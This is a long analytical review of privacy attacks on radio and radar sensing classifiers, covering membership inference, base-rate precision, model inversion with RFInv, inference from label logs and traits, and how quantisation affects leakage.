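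| Authorised and other users equal in power | 78.0 | 47.7 | 62.83 |
| Authorised and other users equal in phase shift | 85.7 | 57.7 | 71.71 |
| Authorised users weaker | 62.7 | 91.3 | 77.01 |

Setting 2 has a different target, which identifies which of 20 devices sent a signal. It is trained on 2,000 signals and classifies 92.85% of new ones correctly. The provider sends each device its classification scores, and the attacker overhears them, so he needs no surrogate. He trains the inference model on the scores of 1,000 known members, half of the target's training data, and 1,000 non-members. On the other 1,000 members and another 1,000 non-members, the model correctly identifies 96.7% of members and 99.05% of non-members, which gives the average of 97.88%.

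### What the attack may have recognised

Information about individual training records seems unlikely to reach the attacker in setting 1. His surrogate trains on his own 1,000 signals, so those are the only ones it could memorise. The target influences the surrogate only through decisions to admit or refuse, and a target that is nearly always right makes the same decisions whichever signals it trained on. The surrogate computes Ŷ from X, so Ŷ contains no information that isn't already in X. The inference model is in effect an ordinary classifier that predicts which of two groups a signal came from.

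The groups differed in ways that such a classifier could use. Authorised users had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB in the main run, compared with 3 dB for the others, a factor of five in power if the noise was the same. When Shi and colleagues gave both kinds of user the same power, accuracy fell from 88.62% to 62.83%. They conclude that power matters more to the attack than phase. A simpler explanation is that the attack was telling users apart rather than detecting membership.

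How far that explains the result depends on whose signals were in each group, and the papers are ambiguous about this. They describe 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, then say that half of "these samples" are QPSK signals from authorised users and half are from other users.

If the sentence describes only the non-members, modulation partly reveals membership. The target's training data contained QPSK signals from authorised users and BPSK signals from everyone else, so about half the members would be BPSK, while none of the non-members would be. An attacker who labelled every BPSK signal a member and every QPSK signal a non-member would correctly classify about half the members and all the non-members, or 75% overall, without querying the target. Equalising power or phase wouldn't remove the difference in modulation, yet accuracy in those two runs was below 75%.

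The sentence might instead describe the two groups together. In that case, the members are the authorised users' signals and the non-members are other users', so an attack that recognises authorised users needs no information about the training data. This interpretation fits the fall in accuracy at equal power and phase better, but it conflicts with Shi and Sagduyu's statement that non-member signals in this setting can come from the members' devices.

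One result does suggest that the attack detected something finer than the user's identity. Shi and Sagduyu made slightly altered versions of each signal, ten at each level of alteration, and averaged the inference model's scores. At the lowest level, the share of members identified fell from 85.7% to 54.1%. If that alteration is spread evenly over 32 features, each changes by about 1.8% of its maximum, which should leave a device's typical power and phase recognisable. But neural networks can be sensitive to small changes for reasons unrelated to membership, so this is weak evidence. Taking the highest score instead of the average identified every member, but also wrongly labelled 57% of non-members as members.

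The result is unfavorable to an attacker in any case, because a second recording of the same transmission would probably differ from the original at least as much as these altered versions did.

Setting 2 is a better test in one respect, because the attacker sees the target's own scores, which could reveal what the target has memorised. But all the non-member signals come from a separate device in a different location. A classifier that chooses among 20 devices has no correct label for a 21st, so its scores for that device are likely to look unusual. An attack could reach 97.88% just by detecting those unusual scores.

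Shi and Sagduyu had the data to test whether the attack detects membership. They measured the target's accuracy on 2,000 signals that it hadn't trained on, from the same 20 devices as its training signals. If the attack labelled most of these signals as members, it was recognising devices, whereas labelling most as non-members would mean it was detecting membership. They don't report how the attack classified them.

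An intruder may not care whether the attack detects membership in the training data or only recognises authorised devices. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that he would use it to learn what authorised signals look like and then imitate them, which only requires recognising an authorised device. However, he can already do that by watching which devices the provider admits, as he did to train his surrogate. The distinction matters much more when the training data came from people, because whether someone's data was included may itself be private.

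### When almost nobody is a member

Both settings use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a "member" verdict look more reliable than it would usually be. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of 10,000 people in a town were patients at a clinic that recorded 100 of them to train a fall detector. The insurer has a recording of each person and an attack with the error rates of setting 1. The attack correctly flags 86 of the 100 members but also wrongly flags 8.5% of the other 9,900 people, or about 840, so only about 9% of the people it flags are members. With the error rates of setting 2, it flags 97 members and 94 non-members, so about 51% of the people it flags are members.

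The share of "member" verdicts that are right is called precision. If a fraction p of the candidates are members,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The table applies this to the published attacks, in percent.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Precision, half are members | Precision, 10% are members | Precision, 1% are members |
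|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1, stronger signals | 85.7 | 8.5 | 91.0 | 52.9 | 9.3 |
| Setting 1, weaker signals | 62.7 | 8.7 | 87.8 | 44.4 | 6.8 |
| Setting 2 | 96.7 | 0.95 | 99.0 | 91.9 | 50.7 |

A "member" label multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is about 10 in setting 1 and 102 in setting 2. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the ratio must be 99 or more for at least half of the "member" labels to be correct. An attack with an FPR of 8.5% can reach that ratio only by lowering its FPR, because even a TPR of 100% would give a ratio of less than 12.

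For this reason, researchers now usually report how many members an attack finds at a fixed, low false positive rate. To show what average accuracy hides, Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone. Dodd and colleagues add a legal reason to focus on the members an attack can identify with confidence, which is that the test under European data protection law is whether an attacker is reasonably likely to be able to single somebody out.

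Shi and Sagduyu report one pair of error rates for each experiment. Their inference model outputs a probability, so they could have raised the threshold and counted how many members it still identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack can perform poorly at one threshold and be precise at another, so the 9% at their chosen threshold may not be the attack's best result.

### Testing for a recording and testing for a person

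Shi and Sagduyu ask how to classify a new signal from a device whose other signals were in the training data. They say it is a non-member by definition but shares most of its characteristics with the members. The same problem arises with people. Suppose the training data includes 40 walks that Ruth made past a hallway radar to enrol, and an attacker records her 41st. A record-level test should classify the new walk as a non-member, while a person-level test should classify Ruth as a member.

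*Differentially Private Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG-DP) for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition* (Zakariyya, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses both meanings of membership. In its discussion of threats, an attacker tries to determine whether a record belongs to a person whose data trained the model, but its formal definition concerns whether the record itself was in the training data. Ruth's 41st walk is a member only in the first sense, so an attack's answer could be right by one definition and wrong by the other.

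Their experiment used public recordings made with a 5.8 GHz radar at a centre run by the British charity Age UK. To test a defence, they attacked an activity classifier with a trained attack model, shadow models, labels alone, and a rule that counts every correctly classified record as a member. For the trained attack model and the rule, they measured leakage by total accuracy, which does not show how many of the errors were non-members labelled as members.

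To test a membership attack, researchers need groups that differ only in what the attack is meant to detect. For a record-level test, they can split one set of recordings at random. Dodd and colleagues do this with images, training each model on a random half of the data and using the other half as non-members. With recordings of people walking, both halves would contain the same people, so recognising someone wouldn't help the attack. For a person-level test, researchers would have to assign people to the two groups at random, keeping each person's recordings together.

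A person-level test must also use people who are absent from the inference model's own training data, because radar data identify people so well. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed in *ImmCOGNITO* that millimetre-wave recordings of hand gestures carry information about who made them, even when nobody has labelled them by person. Suppose an attacker trains an inference model on some walks by Ruth, marked "member", and some by her neighbour, marked "non-member". If he tests it on other walks by the same two people, the model can succeed just by telling Ruth from her neighbour, without detecting membership.

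Small groups make low false positive rates hard to measure. If an experiment has 20 non-members (people outside the training set), one false accusation gives a false positive rate of 5%. Measuring a rate of 1% takes at least 100 non-members, and XGait has 27 people in total. Recording each person more often doesn't solve this, because 100 walks by one unusual person may all produce the same error.

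An attacker with many recordings of one person also can't conclude that the person was in the training data as soon as any one recording is classified as a member. If each recording had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, this rule would misclassify a non-member with 100 recordings 63% of the time. The attacker has to combine the scores another way, such as averaging them, and then measure the false positive rate per person.

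*Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in mmWave Sensing via Membership Inference Attacks* (Rayl, Chien and colleagues, 2025) applies the attack to the kind of radar used in the hallway example. Here too, how much the attack proves about membership depends on whether the non-members were new recordings of the same people or recordings of different people, and on how many non-members it wrongly labelled as members.

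### The nearest case outside radio

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones and watches capture how a person moves, as radio sensing does. Zhao, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications*, ran a person-level test on data from these motion sensors. They attacked encoders, which are networks that learn from unlabelled recordings to turn each one into a list of numbers. Engineers can later build a classifier on these lists. The attacker submits recordings and sees the lists.

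The attack makes 100 altered versions of a recording and measures how much the encoder's output varies between them. If the person is moving, it smooths over 20 of the recording's 120 time steps. If the person is still, it multiplies the accelerometer readings by a random factor between 10 and 40. Zhao and colleagues expect more variation for members, because the encoder recognises some altered versions of a training recording and not others. Label-only attacks on classifiers rely on the opposite pattern, in which training records can be altered more before their label changes. Both patterns can hold, because a label may stay the same while the values that determine it change.

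Zhao and colleagues used three public datasets and two types of encoder, LIMU-BERT and SimCLR. The table gives the loss of an activity classifier built on each encoder (lower is better). The last column gives the percentage of member recordings that the attack found at a 1% false positive rate when the attacker had similar data of their own.

| Encoder | Dataset | Loss, training recordings | Loss, unused recordings from the same distribution | Loss, new people | Members found |
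|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMU-BERT | HHAR | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.735 | 7.0 |
| LIMU-BERT | MotionSense | 0.001 | 0.137 | 0.153 | 2.1 |
| LIMU-BERT | UCI | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.491 | 2.3 |
| SimCLR | HHAR | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.713 | 9.2 |
| SimCLR | MotionSense | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 9.9 |
| SimCLR | UCI | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.241 | 2.3 |

The best attack found 9.9% of members, nearly ten times the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, its "member" verdicts would be right about 9% of the time. Setting 1 of the radio attack has similar precision, although it finds 86% of members. Attackers without similar data found between 0.6% and 8.6% of members, and did worse than chance in two of the six cases.

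Zhao and colleagues take the large loss on new people in HHAR as a sign that the encoder overfitted. But in the middle column of losses, LIMU-BERT did almost as well on unused recordings from the same people as on its training recordings. About 90% of the gap between training recordings and new people's recordings appears only when the people change. The encoder may have learned how the members move, which would be person-level membership. However, HHAR had only two non-members, users 7 and 8, and they may instead have moved in ways that are hard to classify.

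Retraining the encoder with users 7 and 8 included and two other users left out would distinguish between these explanations. If the attack then classified users 7 and 8 as members and the other two as non-members, its output would depend on the training data. If it still classified users 7 and 8 as non-members, its output would depend on how those users move.

MotionSense offers somewhat better evidence of memorisation. Recordings from new people in this dataset were only slightly harder than unused ones, yet the attack on SimCLR found 9.9% of members. But there were only three non-members, and the attack on LIMU-BERT found 2.1% of members.

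### Weak on average, strong against a few people

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that such problems are widespread. It sets conditions that an attack must meet to be a real threat. The model must be one that somebody would deploy, so it can't be badly overfitted or far less accurate than the best available. The attack must be practical to run, and when 10% of candidates are members, at least 95% of those it labels as members must be members. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset reviewed, 16 met this precision standard, but no attack met all the conditions at once. The radio attack also falls short of the 95% standard, with precision of 53% in one setting and 92% in the other at the same base rate.

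The review also finds a paradox in what membership can reveal. If the training data cover only part of a population, someone outside the data may match everything the attacker knows about a member, so the attacker can't be certain of any further fact about that member. If the data cover everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument is good for traits that vary between members, but weaker when all the members share the sensitive trait, as patients of one clinic do. The review acknowledges that membership alone can then breach privacy, and gives data from mental health studies and addiction treatment as examples.

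Another of its objections is that verdicts are inconsistent, because retraining a model can change which records an attack flags. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides a reply. For each of seven medical datasets, the researchers trained 200 models on random selections of patients, so each patient was in the training data of about half the models. They could then compare how models trained with and without a given record scored it. Differences between patients, hospitals or machines can't be mistaken for membership in this design, because each comparison uses the same record.

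They summarise each record's exposure as

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the record's log-odds score in the models that trained on it ("in") and those that didn't ("out"), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it a higher score than a model that wasn't. In the earlier example, one of Ruth's walks averaged 3 in the models that trained on it and 1.5 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so its AUC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. Correctly identifying one record is enough to expose a patient, so Knolle and colleagues assign each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records.

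Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few patients for whom they worked much better, and for some they were nearly perfect. A low average therefore doesn't mean that everyone is safe. The usual remedy is to measure the average at a low false positive rate, but the researchers found that this can miss these patients too.

Knolle and colleagues count an AUC of 0.95 as near-perfect. If both bell curves have the same width, an attacker who allows a false positive rate of 0.1% identifies a patient with that AUC 22% of the time. A "member" verdict is then right 96% of the time at a base rate of 10%, which meets the review's standard of precision, and 69% of the time at a base rate of 1%. The review's doubts therefore do not apply to the most exposed patients, though they hold for most people. An attacker, who can estimate the same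 AUC from his own reference models, may also be able to tell which patients are the most exposed.

The exposed records tend to be unusual. In a set of mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, although the model was trained only to predict breast density. If gait data behave similarly, a volunteer with a limp is at higher risk than average.

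Exposure also rose with model size. On a dataset of skin images, the attack didn't reach an AUC of 0.95 for any patient with a small network, but it did for about one in ten with a large network pretrained on millions of other images. Even the small network had about 1.5 million parameters, so the results don't transfer directly to an 11 KB gesture classifier.

Another experiment by Knolle and colleagues has the same problem as setting 2. They attacked two published chest X-ray models, each trained at a different hospital, and used each hospital's images as non-members for the other's model. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. Because both exceed 0.5, the results can't be explained by one hospital's images alone being easier for any model. But each model may do better on images from its own hospital, including those it never trained on. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would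 also face such differences between groups. That is a good reason to test under these conditions, but it doesn't show how much of the AUC came from membership.

The method of the 200 models would suit radar, because its networks take little compute to train. Twenty volunteers form 190 pairs, so a researcher with recordings of 20 people could train 190 small networks and leave a different pair out of each. Every volunteer would then be absent from 19 networks and present in 171, so the same recordings of their walking would serve as member data for some networks and non-member data for others. Leaving out two people instead of half of them also avoids a problem the review finds in image studies, which often overfit their models by training on only part of the data. No published radar study seems to have done this.

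## Can the outputs be turned back into a person's movements or traits?

Unlike a membership test, which concerns the people whose recordings trained a classifier, model inversion in the form that matters most for radio sensing concerns the people walking past it now. The attacker obtains the scores the classifier gave to someone's walk and tries to reconstruct the walk from them. In February 2026, Han and colleagues published RFInv, which they describe as the first such attack on radio sensing. On average, its reconstructions scored 0.78 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and the target classifier recognised them 86.21% as often as it recognised real recordings.

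### How RFInv works

Like other recent inversion attacks, RFInv trains a second network, the generator, to turn prediction vectors back into inputs. The attacker trains the generator on their own recordings, such as friends walking past a similar radar, and then feeds it the classifier's prediction vector for a victim's walk.

RFInv first converts each probability p in the vector to

z = ln(p) + c

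where c is a constant. A classifier produces probabilities by exponentiating its raw scores and dividing by their total. The logarithm undoes the exponential, and the division only shifts every score by the same amount, so z recovers the raw scores apart from that shift. In the earlier example, Ruth's walk scored 0.88 for Ruth, 0.07 for Ines, 0.03 for a stranger and 0.02 for Tom. If Tom's score on another walk is 0.005, the probability has changed by only 0.015 but its logarithm has changed by 1.39. The generator can use small differences among the unlikely names much more easily in this form.

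Three quantities guide the generator's training. One is the average absolute difference between the reconstruction and the real spectrogram, point by point. Most of a spectrogram is dark background, so a generator can do fairly well on this measure while blurring the bright traces left by the trunk and legs. RFInv therefore adds a loss that compares the brightest points in K small windows:

L = (1/K) · Σₖ [(max W′ₖ − max Wₖ)² + λ · (q′ₖ − qₖ)²]

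Wₖ is the real spectrogram in window k, and W′ₖ is the reconstruction. The q terms are the positions of the brightest points, and λ sets the weight given to position. If the real peak has a brightness of 0.9 in row 20 and the reconstructed peak has a brightness of 0.7 in row 23, the window contributes 0.04 + 9λ.

The last quantity comes from a critic, another network that trains alongside the generator. The critic takes a spectrogram and its prediction vector, and learns to score real spectrograms higher than generated ones. The generator learns to produce spectrograms that the critic scores higher. Against a convolutional gait classifier, the full method reached a relative success of 91.63%. It reached 82.23% without the peak loss, and 73.22% with the peak loss but without the point-by-point loss.

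### What the experiments found

Han and colleagues tested three tasks: using radar to recognise 121 people by gait, Wi-Fi to recognise 22 hand gestures made by 17 people, and radar to recognise the signatures of 30 people. For each task they attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer, all more than 91% accurate on real data. They trained the target on half the classes and the generator on the other half. In the gait task, they used people 1 to 60 for the target and people 61 to 120 for the attack, so the generator was never trained on anyone the target could recognise. In the gesture task this split separates the gestures, but the same volunteers may appear in both halves.

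The similarity scores use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Relative success is the target classifier's accuracy on reconstructions divided by its accuracy on real recordings. The convolutional gait classifier classified 95.30% of real recordings correctly, so a relative success of 91.63% means it classified about 87% of the reconstructions correctly.

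| Task | Similarity (SSIM) | Relative success, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.83 | 89.68 |
| Gestures | 0.81 | 83.91 |
| Signatures | 0.71 | 85.04 |

Three more elaborate published models gave relative success rates between 81% and 83%.

The attack depends heavily on how closely the attacker's recordings resemble the victim's. The next table covers convolutional targets only.

| Attacker's recordings | Victim's recordings | Similarity (SSIM) | Relative success, percent |
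|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, same people | Gait | 0.88 | 97.35 |
| Gait, other people | Gait | 0.84 | 91.6 |
| Signatures from a public dataset | Signatures of ten people in the researchers' own laboratory | 0.66 | 76.32 |
| Wi-Fi gestures | Radar gait | Much lower | Much lower |

The third row is 15 points below the second, but the two rows also differ in task. Using data from another source gives a result about nine points below the 85.04% average for signatures. Part of that gap may come from the small number of people, since the attack also does worse against classifiers with fewer classes. A burglar who records friends in his own hallway is in roughly this position, or a worse one, because Han and colleagues leave large differences between rooms and devices to future work.

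The number of scores mattered less. When the attacker had only the 15 highest of the 60 scores from a 60-person gait classifier, relative success fell from 91.63% to 86.48% and similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Against a ten-person classifier, with all scores available, relative success was 82.49% and similarity was 0.78. The hallway radar has four classes, fewer than any gait classifier in the tests.

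### Where the detail comes from

A vector of probabilities for 60 people contains 59 independent numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. The input contains 3 × 64 × 64, or 12,288, values. Its three layers are probably colour channels, since Han and colleagues convert the spectrograms to greyscale before measuring similarity. If so, only about 4,096 of the values are independent. The vector takes up 1,920 bits at 32 bits per score, while a 64 × 64 greyscale picture takes up 32,768 bits at eight bits per pixel.

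This count doesn't settle whether a walk can be reconstructed. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021), a paper on what classifiers' outputs can hide, notes that a list of real numbers could in theory encode the exact input. 1,920 bits are more than enough to give every walk ever recorded its own number. But a gait classifier is trained to give the same answer for all of Ruth's walks, whatever her speed or route. The training doesn't require it to preserve what distinguishes one of her walks from another, so the generator has to use the attacker's own recordings to fill in whatever is missing.

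The generator will tend to fill in typical details. Suppose three of the attacker's recordings give almost the same vector, but their values at one point in the spectrogram are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the 0.9 comes from a limp. The median, 0.1, has the smallest average absolute difference from the three values, so minimizing that difference trains the generator to leave out the limp. Training against the critic discourages blurred averages and makes the output more realistic, but the realistic details can come from another person's walk.

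The same thing happens with faces. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, introduced the image attack from which RFInv takes its conversion to logarithms and its method of training on shortened vectors. Their target classifier recognised 530 people, and they trained the inverting network on photographs of other celebrities. For a test photograph of a face from the side, the reconstruction was recognisable whether the attacker had the top 10, 50 or 100 scores. With 10 or 50, however, the pose was wrong, and the face looked forwards as in most of the training photographs. With 100, it turned to the side.

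An SSIM of 0.84 therefore needs a baseline. When two pictures have the same average brightness and contrast, the index is essentially their correlation, and any two gait spectrograms correlate to some extent because both show a bright band for the trunk on a dark background. The obvious baseline is to submit the average of the attacker's own spectrograms as the reconstruction for every victim. If that average scored 0.75, the vector would have added 0.09. Han and colleagues report no such baseline. The closest they come is a test with shortened vectors, in which discarding 45 of 60 scores lowered the SSIM by 0.03.

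Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, ran this kind of control on a related attack, which guesses a missing fact about somebody in a model's training data. They compared attackers who could query the model with attackers who could only guess from similar records. In one test on Texas hospital records, each attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records, about 62% of the picks were correct without the model and about 60% with it. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 33%, so the model helped when the attacker knew little. RFInv's generator had recordings of 60 people from the same dataset as its victims, which is closer to the 5,000-record case.

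### What the success rate measures

Relative success is a weak test because the target classifier both produces the vector and labels the reconstruction, so the vector already shows which name the reconstruction must receive. An attacker could score 100% without reconstructing anything. They would submit their own recordings to the target, keep one for each name it can assign, and return the stored recording for whichever name has the highest score in the victim's vector. The target would give that recording the same name as the real walk every time. This requires at least one suitable recording for every name, which seems achievable with recordings of 60 people, since a classifier without a "stranger" class has to assign each of them to somebody.

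It also explains why shortening the vector did so little harm to relative success. The highest score is always among those that remain.

Research on faces has found a further problem with scoring of this kind, which is that it can count reconstructions as successful when they don't resemble the person. Researchers usually check whether a reconstruction shows the right person by using a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attack and target. For one attack, the usual method gave a success rate of 91.39%, while a general-purpose AI model that compared the reconstructions with real photographs accepted 28.37%. Ho and colleagues then gave another classifier reconstructions that didn't resemble the person, and it accepted 89.04% of them. It accepted only 0.94% of ordinary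 photographs of other people.

That inflation arises because those attacks search for any input that raises the target's score, and the search finds patterns that fool classifiers without resembling anyone. RFInv should suffer less from this because its training contains no term for the target's score on the reconstruction. Even so, a high score from the target is not evidence of a good likeness.

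*GAMIN* (2019), an inversion attack on digit classifiers, trains a surrogate of the target along with the generator. The surrogate's accuracy on the reconstructions did not correlate with how often human volunteers could identify them. Few people can read a gait spectrogram, but a computer can measure the step rate and the difference between left and right steps in both the real spectrogram and the reconstruction. Researchers could also check whether a reconstruction of Ruth's walk on Tuesday is closer to that walk than to her walk on Wednesday. If it isn't, the attack has recovered a typical walk for that output vector and little that is specific to Tuesday. They could also test the reconstructions with a gait recogniser trained separately from the target. Han and colleagues report none of these tests.

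Relative success does measure one real danger, impersonation. An attacker who can submit files to a gait-based login needs only a spectrogram that the system accepts as Ruth's, even if it is a poor likeness. But the stored recordings described above would work just as well, and he could prepare them without seeing any of Ruth's vectors.

### When an attacker would have the vector

RFInv rebuilds the input behind a particular output vector, so the attacker needs the vector from the walk he wants to see. Querying the classifier himself gives him only vectors for his own inputs. The attack also doesn't recover the training set. If the hallway radar's scores from this evening leak, the attack could expose Ruth's walk but not the data from the volunteers used to train the factory model.

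Someone who controls the device can often take the spectrogram directly, and Han and colleagues note that devices commonly upload processed spectrograms or features. Inversion is most useful to an attacker when a company deletes the radio data to protect its customers but keeps the scores. The company may believe it has deleted its customers' recorded walks, although an approximate version can still be recovered from the scores.

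A hard label gives the attacker much less to invert, and Han and colleagues don't test one. Every walk labelled "Ruth" would give the generator the same input, so its output couldn't depend on how she walked that evening. The attacker would get one representative picture per name, as Yang and colleagues did when they gave their network only the class. Their pictures were recognisable faces, but always frontal. For the hallway radar, the picture would be based on whichever of the attacker's friends the radar misclassifies as Ruth.

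### What a log of labels reveals

An attacker doesn't need to reconstruct a single step to learn how a household lives. Suppose the hallway lies between the bedrooms, the bathroom and the front door, and the radar stores a name and a time whenever somebody passes. This is an invented day:

| Time | Label | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 01:40, 01:46 | Ruth | She got up for six minutes |
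| 04:15, 04:21 | Ruth | She got up again |
| 07:30 | Ines | She left for work |
| 07:45 | Tom | He left too |
| 09:20, 09:26 | Ruth | She is at home |
| 10:00 | Stranger | Somebody came in |
| 10:35 | Stranger | The visitor left |
| 14:40, 14:47 | Ruth | She is still at home |
| 17:50 | Tom | He came back |
| 18:10 | Ines | She came back |

Apart from the visitor, Ruth seems to have been alone for ten hours. She didn't cross the hall at ten o'clock to open the door, so the visitor probably has a key and may be a carer. One day of entries can't rule out other explanations, but a month of them would show whether the visitor comes every morning and whether Ruth gets up more often at night than she used to. Getting up more often could have a medical cause, though the log can't identify it.

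The classifier's mistakes offer little protection against this. If the radar gets one name in twenty wrong, it will still name Ines correctly on about 19 of 20 working mornings. Most of the information is in the times, since a time of day to the nearest minute carries up to 10.5 bits, while a choice among four labels carries at most two.

*Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (2024) describes a similar threat on phones, where an attacker could run activity recognition on a pedometer app's data to learn the user's daily schedule. It does not measure how much of the schedule the attacker could recover.

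Labels can also reveal traits correlated with them. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows this with a dataset of faces in which the label "attractive" correlates strongly with perceived gender, so anyone who learns the label can better guess the gender. Improving the classifier doesn't prevent this, because even a correct label reveals the trait. For example, a fall detector can't report three falls in a month without revealing that somebody in the home is frail.

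### Health and bodily traits

Han and colleagues argue that recovered spectrograms would expose a limp, poor balance or the freezing of gait that occurs in Parkinson's disease, but they infer this from what real spectrograms contain. They didn't test whether a doctor or a program could find any of these conditions in a reconstruction, and a generator that favours typical walks may remove the irregularities that reveal them. They also mention breathing and heartbeat, but none of their three tasks measures either.

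Ahmed and colleagues argue that raw radar data sent to a server for a simple task, such as recognising gestures, necessarily contain enough information to reconstruct heartbeat, breathing and gait. Breathing would be harder to recover from a classifier's outputs. At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds, so a two-second window covers only half of one. An attacker would have to find the rhythm in small changes across many successive output vectors, from a network trained to filter it out.

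If a classifier identifies people by name, its output already reveals height, weight and sex to anyone who knows the person. Trait inference matters more when the output is supposed to be anonymous, as with activity recognition. The survey by Han and colleagues defines such an attack. Researchers have inferred bodily traits directly from radar data, and *MultiGait* (2026) includes age, gender, height and weight in its tests of several sensors, but inferring them from a radio classifier's outputs appears to be untested.

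The nearest measurement comes from motion sensors worn on the body. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) examined systems that identify people by behaviour, including five gait models. Each model turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two recordings of the same person. The attacker runs the model on recordings of people whose sex is known, trains a simple classifier to predict sex from the embeddings, and applies it to new people.

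In a dataset of 320 men and 320 women, this attack was right 61.9% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the model. In a second dataset, of 30 men and 23 women, it was right 50.2% to 70.4% of the time. If the test group had the same proportions as that dataset, always answering "man" would have been right 56.6% of the time, and the attack did worse than that on three of the five models.

A gait classifier's prediction vector might leak less than these embeddings. Khan and colleagues found a similar difference in eye-movement models. On one dataset, embeddings from a network trained to choose among a fixed set of people revealed sex 57.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a network trained to place similar recordings close together. Many radio classifiers also choose from a fixed set, but eye-movement data is very different from radar data, so the result may not apply to them.

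*Honest-but-Curious Nets* tested what an attacker could infer from a classifier's final outputs, using photographs of celebrities. With an ordinary smile detector's scores, an attacker could guess sex correctly 68.20% of the time, little better than guessing from how common each sex was in the data. The outputs of a detector of three hair colours allowed more accurate guesses, 75.86% compared with 66% for always guessing the more common sex, perhaps because hair colour and sex correlate in those photographs.

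The leak became far larger when the smile detector was deliberately trained to leak. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* describes a detector trained to give higher-confidence scores for one sex than for the other. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for "smiling" both produce the same label, but the difference between them reveals the person's sex. This detector's scores revealed sex 96.02% of the time, and it still recognised smiles 91.60% of the time, compared with 92.15% for the ordinary detector. A manufacturer that received only the scores from its fall detectors could use the same method to learn which residents are women, and a customer who saw only the labels would see no sign of this.

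## Does running on a small device reduce what the answers leak?

Engineers often give privacy as a reason for running a neural network on the device that collects the data. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, note that this keeps the data away from a server that users may not trust. The hallway radar gains this protection. Ahmed and colleagues used raw radar data to link recordings of the same person, but someone who breaks into a server cannot do this with the hallway radar's echoes if they never leave the house.

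Running a classifier on a small device does not by itself reduce what its answers leak. A network with the same weights gives the same probabilities for the same recorded walk, whether it runs in a data centre or on a hallway sensor. Local processing also doesn't protect the volunteers whose recordings trained the factory model, because the manufacturer normally gathers those recordings in one place. A small device can still change what the answers leak, because engineers usually have to shrink the network to fit it and some devices keep learning from their users.

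### Rounding and removing weights

Training usually produces weights of 32 bits each. Quantisation rounds them so that they fit into fewer bits. With b bits a weight can take 2ᵇ values, so in a layer whose weights run from w_min to w_max, the values are a step

s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

apart, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of s. Pruning removes weights instead. It sets every weight between −τ and τ to zero, where τ is a small threshold, so that suitable hardware can skip them.

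Suppose a manufacturer trains the radar's network twice, once with a particular volunteer's walk and once without it, and the weights in one layer range from −0.6 to 0.9. The step is then about 0.006 with 8 bits, 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.5 with 2 bits. The table shows three invented weights. Each cell gives the weight from the run with the walk, then from the run without it.

| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | Pruned at τ = 0.1 |
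|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74, 0.71 | 0.741, 0.712 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.74, 0.71 |
| −0.24, −0.13 | −0.241, −0.129 | −0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 | −0.24, −0.13 |
| 0.04, 0.06 | 0.041, 0.059 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The difference between the two numbers in a cell is the trace that the walk left, and membership attacks rely on such traces. All three traces survive rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits erases the first but makes the third five times as large. Rounding to 2 bits erases all three, along with much of what the weights encoded about everybody else's walks. Pruning erases only the trace in the smallest weight. In a real network, one record can affect thousands of weights, so an attack fails only if rounding erases the differences in nearly all of them.

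### Attacks on shrunken networks

The measurements of this effect come from image, table and text data, not radio data. In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) ran eight membership attacks on networks shrunk by six quantisation methods. On a classifier for 100 kinds of image, 8-bit rounding had virtually no effect. A likelihood-ratio attack was right 87.1% of the time on the original network and between 70.2% and 87.0% of the time at 4 bits, depending on the quantisation method. On a smaller type of network trained on different images, 4 bits gave more protection, and the same attack was right only 53.4% to 65.8% of the time.

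At 2-bit precision, most attacks did no better than guessing, but some of the classifiers were barely better than guessing too. With two of the quantisation methods, the 100-class network correctly classified about 1% of its training images.

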